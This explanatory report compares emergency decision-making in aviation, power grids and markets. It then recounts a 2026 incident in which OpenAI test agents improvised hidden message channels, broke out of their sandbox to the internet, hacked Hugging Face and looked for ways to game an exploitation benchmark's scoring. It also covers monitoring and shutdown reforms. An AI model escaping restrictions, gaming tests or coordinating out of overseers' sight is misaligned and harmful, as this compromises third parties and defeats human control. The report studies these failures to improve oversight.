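The delay mattered more for United 93. FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking by 9:34. Two minutes later, controllers in Cleveland asked the FAA's national command centre whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to phone a nearby base. The command centre replied that people well above them had to make that decision. When it asked headquarters about fighters at 9:49, an official answered that "everybody just left the room", and headquarters never asked for military help.

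United 93 crashed after its passengers fought the hijackers. According to the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, it would otherwise have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. NORAD officials insisted that they would have shot it down, but the commission doubted this because NORAD would have had only 6 to 16 minutes to find the plane, get permission and relay the order to the pilots. If Cleveland's air traffic controllers had called the military at 9:36, NORAD would have had at least 37 minutes.

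### An order that stopped short of the pilots

Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to engage an approaching plane between 10:10 and 10:15. The order reached the north-eastern sector at 10:31, in a chat message. Officers there did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. The pilots sent to Washington from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia had instructions only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that the pilots had the order and had apparently shot down "a couple of aircraft".

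Other fighter pilots did have permission to shoot. An Air National Guard general at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, had contacted the Secret Service after hearing second-hand that it wanted fighters in the air. An agent then relayed instructions from the White House to the general, outside the military chain of command. From 10:42 the general's pilots took off with orders that let the lead pilot decide whether to fire. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew about these pilots that morning.

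Passing the shootdown order on faster could have killed innocent people. At about 10:30 the White House shelter received a report of another hijacked plane five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised an attack on what turned out to be a medical helicopter. Earlier, the FAA had mistakenly reported that American 11 was still flying towards Washington, and NORAD had launched the Langley fighters to meet it after it had already crashed.

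Two other decisions that morning went well. At 9:25 the FAA's command centre stopped all take-offs nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing it. At 9:42 its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every plane to land at the nearest airport, and about 4,500 landed without incident. Because the order covered every plane, Sliney did not need to know which ones were hijacked. If the danger had already passed, the order would have stranded passengers and cost airlines money, but it would not have destroyed an airliner.

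### The open line and its later tests

During the September 11 attacks, the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a separate conference call. The FAA did not join the Pentagon's call until 48 minutes after it began, and its representative had no responsibility for hijackings.

The FAA then created the Domestic Events Network, an always-open telephone conference. According to *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral* (Zinser, 2006), NORAD, air traffic facilities and the Department of Homeland Security monitor it continuously. Controllers report suspicious aircraft directly to the network, which removes most of the steps that delayed the warnings in 2001. But Zinser, then the Transportation Department's acting inspector general, found that four of the five old procedures were still in force alongside the new one.

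A fast line also spreads mistakes quickly. In June 2004 a plane carrying the governor of Kentucky to President Reagan's funeral flew to Washington with a broken transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar. The FAA had let the plane enter the restricted area around the capital, but then described the fault wrongly over the network and failed to recognise the plane on radar. The authorities evacuated the Capitol.

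A harder test came on 21 October 2009, when the two pilots of Northwest Flight 188 became absorbed in a conversation about work schedules and flew past Minneapolis. Under FAA rules, controllers were supposed to treat a plane as possibly suspicious after five minutes without radio contact, but this one was silent for 77 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes how controllers handed the flight from one to the next, some without realising that its pilots had never checked in. One manager did not raise the alarm because the plane had moved to another centre's screens, and another expected the airline to reach the pilots. When the duty manager in Minneapolis finally called the network, she believed that someone else had already done so.

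AVweb's *Northwest Flight 188 Fallout Brings Changes To FAA* reports that other agencies did not learn the plane had lost contact until an hour and nine minutes after the pilots' last message. FAA head Randy Babbitt said controllers should have reported it within five to ten minutes, according to MPR News' *FAA* (2009), and the agency promised better training. Controllers told NTSB investigators that planes fell silent several times a shift and usually answered again soon, so controllers had come to treat silence as routine.

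In June 2023 the pilot of a small jet stopped answering controllers at 1:28 p.m., probably because the cabin had lost pressure. Fighters reached the jet at about 3:20, shortly before it crashed in Virginia. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on that flight does not give the time the FAA notified the military, so the gap of nearly two hours does not show how well the network performed.

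Emergency lines also need regular checks. In May 2025 the FAA discovered that a different hotline, between the Pentagon and controllers at Reagan National Airport, had not worked since 2022, according to the BBC's *Pentagon hotline linked to DC airport 'inoperable' since 2022*. Controllers could still use ordinary landlines (Fortune, 2025), which may be why nobody had noticed.

### A blackout that nobody saw coming

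On 14 August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio spread across eight states and Ontario. It affected an estimated 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the failure to the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
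| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, and its operators do not notice |
| 3:05 | The first of three major power lines sags into a tree and shuts off |
| 3:32 | The second line fails |
| 3:41 | The third line fails; operators are starting to realise that something is wrong with their computers |
| 4:06 | Another major line shuts off, and the overload begins to spread beyond northern Ohio |
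| 4:10–4:13 | Most of the blackout happens |

The operators had 112 minutes between the software failure and the start of the wider collapse, but for most of that time they did not know they were in an emergency. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages when the servers running the software failed. They restarted the servers without checking with the control room that the alarms worked. Neighbouring grid operators phoned about line failures, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and doubted the callers. The regional coordinator could not correct them in time, because an engineer had switched off the automatic runs of its monitoring program and forgotten to turn them back on.

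The task force concluded that by about 3:46, the only way to prevent the blackout might have been to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. That would have meant deliberately blacking out a large part of both cities, and nobody tried. The area also had no automatic system to disconnect customers when the voltage fell too low.

After 4:10 nobody could have conferred in time, because automatic relays disconnected lines and power stations within seconds. The relays protected the equipment, so utilities could restore most of the supply within days, but each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines. An automatic action that is safe for one power station can therefore make the whole system less stable.

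### Mandatory rules and the Texas freeze

Grid reliability rules were voluntary in 2003. The task force called for mandatory standards under government oversight, better training for operators (ACHR News, 2004), and a single organisation to write and enforce the rules (Oil & Gas Journal, *Task force*, 2004). Congress agreed in 2005, and the standards became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them.

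After standards became mandatory, some operators still could not see trouble coming. In September 2011 a failure in Arizona spread to southern California and Mexico in 11 minutes and cut power to about 2.7 million customers. The two bodies' joint review found that operators knew too little about what was happening on neighbouring grids.

In February 2021, extreme cold froze power stations and gas wells in Texas. An American grid should run at 60 cycles a second, and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Early on 15 February, the frequency in Texas stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more power stations would have disconnected automatically to prevent damage, and the entire grid might have collapsed.

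Texas's grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers, and the frequency recovered. A complete collapse could have left the state without power for weeks. The operator could act immediately because it already had the authority and a numerical threshold for acting. FirstEnergy's operators lacked a comparable threshold in 2003.

The fallback was still dangerous. Utilities had planned to rotate the outages, but they had to cut so much power that some homes stayed dark for days in freezing weather. Some cuts also hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, because the facilities' owners had not registered them as critical. Texas later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

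The standards had covered how to operate the grid far better than how to prepare power stations for cold. After a similar freeze in Texas in 2011, federal regulators had recommended protecting equipment against the weather, but doing so remained voluntary. The first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect only in 2023. No federal body sets equivalent reliability rules for the gas supply.

### Five seconds in the futures market

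On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together, and their reports appear in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. Its computer program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new long-term buyers had appeared.

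| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:45 | The price of the contracts falls by about 5 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers pause trading in the contracts for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to rise |
| 2:45–3:00 | Some individual shares trade for a penny, others for $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

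In the flash crash, the fastest part of the fall took about four minutes, too little time for regulators and exchanges to confer and agree on a response. The exchange's system paused trading automatically because pending orders threatened to move the price too far at once. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the pause relieved some of the selling pressure and attracted buyers. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping.

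The exchange did not need to know the cause of the crash either. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel. The regulators' report had not mentioned those orders.

The pause covered only one product. In the separate market for individual shares, many firms stopped trading when their own systems detected unusual prices. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together they left almost no buyers. The market-wide halts in place at the time did not apply because the fall never reached their threshold. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

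### Price limits and the halts of March 2020

Regulators first introduced trading pauses for individual shares, then began replacing them with price limits in 2013. Exchanges now reject trades too far above or below a share's recent average price. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops on every exchange for at least five minutes.

The new limits worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when they caused nearly 1,300 trading halts, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders value these funds from the prices of the shares, and they struggled to do so while many of the shares were halted or had not yet started trading. The halts prevented trades at a penny, but some funds still sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

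Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. now stops trading for 15 minutes. This rule first halted trading on 9 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and again on 12, 16 and 18 March.

| Date | Fall in the S&P 500 by the end of the day |
|---|---|
| 9 March | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 5.2% |

The halts were meant to give people time to check prices and find buyers. Prices still ended below the halt threshold on three of the four days, but investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, so the declines do not show that the halts failed. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. However, its members had helped design or run the system, and nobody can observe what would have happened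 on those days without it.

The main argument against such halts is that they can bring on the fall they are meant to stop, because traders who expect the market to close after a 7 per cent fall may rush to sell at 6 per cent. The working group found no significant sign of this in March 2020. But Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a mathematical model in which prices become much more volatile near the threshold, and found some support for it in market data (*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2024).

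China's experience also suggests that the choice of thresholds matters. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the second time it was open for less than half an hour that day. Regulators then suspended the rule. With only two percentage points between the thresholds, investors who feared being locked in had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

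### When to act without asking

These cases suggest four conditions for pre-authorised action: a measurable trigger, a safe state to fall back to, a known owner and a tolerable level of harm from false alarms. An emergency shutdown of an AI system would have to meet them too.

| Action | Trigger | Safe state | Owner | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a silent plane | Five minutes without contact | None needed, since it only passes on information | Unclear when several controllers handle the flight | A wasted call |
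| Land every plane | A judgement that more hijackings are likely | Planes on the ground | The FAA's operations manager | Stranded passengers and lost money |
| Shoot down an airliner | None agreed in 2001 | None | Unclear in 2001 | Everyone on board |
| Cut off electricity customers | A fall in frequency or voltage | A smaller grid that still runs | The grid operator | Hours without power, which can kill in extreme cold |
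| Pause trading in futures | A price about to move too far | No trading | The exchange | A few seconds' delay |
| Halt the share market | A 7 per cent fall | No trading | The exchanges | Investors cannot sell for 15 minutes |

A trigger is useful only if people can trust the measurement behind it. FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms that had stopped working without warning, so a trigger system also needs a signal that it is still running. For example, the control room could have received a test alarm every few minutes and treated a missing one as an emergency.

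The rule for reporting silent planes had a clear trigger and took almost no effort to follow, but it failed in 2009 because each person could assume that someone else had made the report. A better rule would assign the report to the controller who last spoke to the pilots, or have a computer send it automatically after five minutes of silence. An automatic system would need to filter out routine silences, or the people receiving the reports might start to ignore them.

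Sliney's order shows that a person can sometimes act quickly without a numerical trigger. Nobody had written a rule for landing every plane in the country, but Sliney was in charge of the system and could choose an action that was safe even if the information was wrong. The case for keeping a person involved in the decision is stronger when a mistaken action would do more harm.

For an irreversible action such as shooting down an airliner, officials can decide beforehand who may give the order instead of setting an automatic rule. Later in September 2001, the Pentagon authorised two Air Force generals to order a shoot-down as a last resort if there was no time to reach the President. This shortened the chain of command but still required a named person to judge whether an approaching aircraft was a hijacked airliner or a medical helicopter.

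## What went wrong when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. AI agents are programs that use an AI model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had meant to keep these agents off the internet. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

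The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them, and that agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents left messages for one another on a shared server that supplied their software, used it to reach the internet, and searched Hugging Face for information about the test.

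About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. Within 13 hours of first doing so, they had administrator access to several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test.

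### From the first signs to public confirmation

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report, which uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent without internet access tries to get online through the software server and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving messages for one another on the server |
| 26 May | Agents get online through the server; around this time an OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet use |
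| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff let it continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server, and responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems |
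| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms this publicly |

Accounts of the attack give different start dates because they count from different events. OpenAI's account starts on 8 July, when its agents got back online. Hugging Face's timeline starts early on 9 July, with the first action its investigators could reconstruct, mainly from records on an outside computer the agents had taken over. *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* (Tom's Hardware), relaying a Reuters report, also gives a date of around 9 July. California's lawsuit describes an intrusion of roughly two and a half days, which fits the period from 11 to 13 July when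 the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

### Were the early warnings clear?

Unheeded warnings fit this case best of the four failures that disaster reviews keep reporting. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The warning in late May may have been the most valuable. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), on 11 June, about two weeks after its staff noticed the message board, OpenAI began training the model that later drove most of the attack. The new model could access the same server and learn from the messages there. If staff had closed the channel in those two weeks, the model might not have picked up the habit, though OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised such channels elsewhere in training.

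Agents had already misused Hugging Face on 26 May, when they found login tokens that users had accidentally exposed and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack. It does not say in its report whether anyone noticed the misuse at the time.

The alert on 27 June was more specific. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board and moving through OpenAI's internal network, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons or said how many alerts they usually handled, so outsiders cannot tell whether warning fatigue played a part. The test was meant to show whether agents could hack software, so staff may have thought it was working as planned.

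Stopping that run would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack came from new runs that began on or after 7 July. OpenAI responded much more firmly on 5 July, when it took the compromised server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's developer. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Responders had repaired the server, but the agents still looked for ways around their restrictions and soon found new flaws.

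### Two companies with half the evidence each

The OpenAI responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. As in Katrina, people close to the problem had seen something important that their leaders did not know about or did not understand.

Later that month, the gap was between the two companies. Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts had been too slow.

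Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing the attacker's commands. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face still could not tell which model had carried out the attack.

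OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, while investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had come across the name of OpenAI's software server while investigating. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found that name, so it is unclear how much sooner they could have linked the attack to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues report that on 10 July Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents' requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server.

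The attack on Hugging Face was long over by 20 July, but agents had continued to break into OpenAI's own systems. If OpenAI had suspected its own tests when it read the disclosure on 16 July, it could have stopped the agents before the most serious of those break-ins, on 19 July.

Not knowing who was responsible could also have misled governments. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the type of model was still unknown and that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. The attackers turned out to be closed models, and Hugging Face had needed an open one to investigate them. Schneier, a security expert, argued that the same attack by a Chinese company's model "would be an international crisis".

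### Who could stop the agents?

Only OpenAI could shut the agents down, because they ran on its computers. Hugging Face could lock them out of its own systems, which was easier than it might have been because a large share of the agents had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, the day before the lockout. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why they stopped.

It is less clear who inside OpenAI could make the decision. The company now plans to clarify "decision rights" for pausing an activity, isolating systems, notifying those affected and approving a restart, which implies that these were not clear enough before. But its report describes no dispute over authority. On 27 June, staff considered stopping the test but advised that this was unnecessary, so the problem that day looks more like poor judgement than a lack of authority, and there is little evidence of confusion over who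 was in charge.

The evidence for slow decisions is stronger. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI has not said how much of the delay was spent working out what was happening and how much was spent getting approval to act.

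OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to switch off. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work using the main model's family, but it later found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### How independent was the investigation?

Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details by 24 July, and that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, the same day as Wijk and colleagues' investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

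The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents, such as which models were involved, how they had worked together and whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The outside investigators therefore did not assess why staff let the test continue on 27 June, and almost everything known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI.

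There are good reasons to trust the findings about the agents. METR took no payment, and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues also disagreed with OpenAI (2026), which had said in July that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. They found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

The investigation's independence was also limited in other ways. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the text discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI also gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledged that they had not wanted to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced how they drafted the report. To read most of the material, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol,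 which had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and they caught it making errors.

Wijk and colleagues carried out a useful outside check on the agents' behaviour, but it was not an independent accident investigation by the standard of the National Transportation Safety Board. The board does not need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash, and the airline does not choose the board's questions.

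### What OpenAI changed

According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) as of security. The company is adding separate layers of protection so that one flaw no longer opens a path to the internet, and training its models to avoid unauthorised access.

OpenAI's changes to its emergency procedures address the mistake of 27 June more directly. It has expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

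This is close to the pre-authorised action that power grids and stock exchanges use. It suits AI tests because a mistaken pause wastes only time and computing power. A person still has to respond, but OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI made this judgement after the attack, when it knew what to look for. An alert had also reached staff in June, so earlier detection would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

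### What did governments learn, and when?

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, without naming them. OpenAI does not say in its technical report when it told any government agency. Neither company describes asking for state or federal help, so the case offers almost no evidence about slow handoffs between levels of government. Both companies hired outside security specialists and repaired their own systems.

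State officials had to seek information from OpenAI after the breach. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined 15 others in demanding transparency from the company. The announcement said OpenAI had "released" the model in July, but the model was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that by late August, Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI and other attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

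California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

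California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its inquiry. According to the complaint, quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI answered subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If the state can prove this, it would be a clear case of vital information not reaching officials, and more serious than the confusion in July because it would have been deliberate.

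OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the lawsuit targeted something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Sabin gives this some support, reporting that Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had hacked real systems during testing. But the defence also supports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because the more common such behaviour is, the easier it should have been to foresee. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases only after the July attack, however, so OpenAI's own warnings in May and June are better evidence for California.

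### One attack that killed nobody

The break-in was a mild test of emergency response. Nobody died, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test, not cause damage, and OpenAI could still switch them off once it understood what was happening. Officials did not have to order an evacuation or decide which hospitals to help first.

Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared. It had the staff and computers to run a large AI model itself and use it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which few hospitals or water companies could do. OpenAI also helped with the investigation, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised that help. If criminals had been running the agents, nobody would have phoned Hugging Face to report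 the stolen credentials.

One case also cannot show how often AI companies miss such warnings. The other incidents California cites could show whether OpenAI's staff usually caught the warnings in time, but the company has not made most of those incidents public.

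## Who would run the US response to an AI crisis today?

As of December 2026, who would run the response depends on what the AI system has damaged. If criminals used a model to break into hospital networks, the FBI and CISA would lead the federal response. If a model's mistake blacked out several states, the Energy Secretary could give orders to power companies, and FEMA could send generators. If AI agents escaped their developer's control but had not yet hurt anyone, no federal law or published plan would clearly put an official in charge.

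Officials also have more power to help victims than to stop the model. The table lists the main powers. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models.

| Task | Who can do it | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Frontier developers, by monitoring their own models | No federal law; a voluntary accord | A company may misjudge its own warnings |
| Detect | The National Security Agency (NSA), by testing how well models can hack | Executive Order 14409 | Developers choose whether to give it access |
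| Detect | CISA, from incident reports | Federal information security law | Only federal civilian agencies have to report |
| Decide | The President, on federal aid | Stafford Act | Brings money and supplies, not control of a developer |
| Decide | The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office, each for its own part | Presidential Policy Directive 41 | None of them commands the others |
| Compel | The Energy Secretary, over power companies | Federal Power Act | Covers only the electricity supply |
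| Compel | The FBI, over infected computers | A court warrant | Needs a judge, and does not reach computers abroad |
| Compel | California's attorney general, over frontier developers | State AI law | Mainly fines after the event |
| Inform the public | FEMA, governors and local officials, through phone alerts | Federal alerting laws | They need to know what to tell people |

### Could the President declare an AI emergency?

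Most AI incidents would not count as a "major disaster" under the Stafford Act, because the term covers only natural catastrophes, fires, floods and explosions. The President could declare a major disaster if a faulty model raised the pressure in a gas pipeline until it exploded, but not if the model shut the pipeline down in January and people died of cold.

An event counts as an "emergency" if a state needs federal help, whatever the cause. President Bush declared an emergency in New York after the blackout of August 2003, so a blackout caused by an AI system would probably qualify, as would an attack on hospitals.

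A loss of control is a less certain case, but the President can also declare an emergency to avert a catastrophe, and that power could cover a loss of control before anyone is hurt. The President might not need to wait for a governor's request, as was true after the Oklahoma City bombing.

A Stafford Act declaration would release FEMA's money and supplies. Spending is initially limited to $5 million per emergency, but the President can exceed that. The Act does not let anyone order a private company to stop running a model or hand over its records. FEMA could help a hospital treat patients while its computers were down, but someone else would have to deal with the AI agents attacking those computers.

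### A cyber directive with an unfinished plan

Presidential Policy Directive 41 deals more directly with the attack itself. It applies to events that endanger computers, networks or the equipment they control. In a significant incident, the directive's three lead agencies (the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence) form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which the National Security Council can also convene. The group coordinates the agencies' work, but the directive leaves each agency's authority and chain of command unchanged. If the FBI wanted to keep watching a group of rogue agents to gather evidence and CISA wanted to cut them off at once, the dispute would have to go to the White House.

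The directive would cover AI agents that hack a company, but it would not obviously cover a model that taught someone to make a dangerous biological virus, because no computer would be under threat. In that case, health officials and the FBI would have to work out their roles under other plans.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan turns the directive into procedures. The version in force dates from 2016, two years before Congress created CISA. CISA published a draft update in December 2024 (CISA, 2024) and later extended the comment deadline to 14 February 2025. In late November 2026, Matthews still described the update as a draft in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

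The draft sorts incidents into six levels, from "white" (unconfirmed or insignificant) to "black" (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives). The scale works for an attack whose damage is already visible, but an early warning of an AI crisis could be rated very low. OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 would probably have been rated white or green, even though agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

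CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025) acknowledges that the country needs more detailed planning than one document can provide. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that new guidance told CISA staff what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

### The June order and the September accord

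President Trump's main order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was signed on 2 June 2026. It is mostly about preventing attacks and names nobody to lead the response to an AI incident. It tells CISA to strengthen civilian government networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools. The Treasury, NSA and CISA must also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the tasks, the first of which were due by 2 July.

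Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order bars using it to require a licence or permit for new models.

The scheme would help officials prepare for a new model's hacking ability, but they could easily miss other dangers. The threshold does not measure whether a model can help make biological weapons or tends to resist its developer's control. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release, but OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have asked the government to assess the model during development, but nothing would have required it to.

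On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not break into systems in unintended ways.

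The accord had no dates until December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have now promised to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. There is no date for the auditors to finish. If the companies keep these promises, more people will be able to notice a warning like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed in June. But the four layers only require those people to report within the company, so the government could still find out last.

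### A White House task force without CISA

President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Trump said it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups (quoted in Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

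The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, so it should finish around mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that at its first official meeting it commissioned a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and how to control models and hold people accountable for them. This is policy work and doesn't make the task force a command centre, although the White House would probably turn to its members in a crisis.

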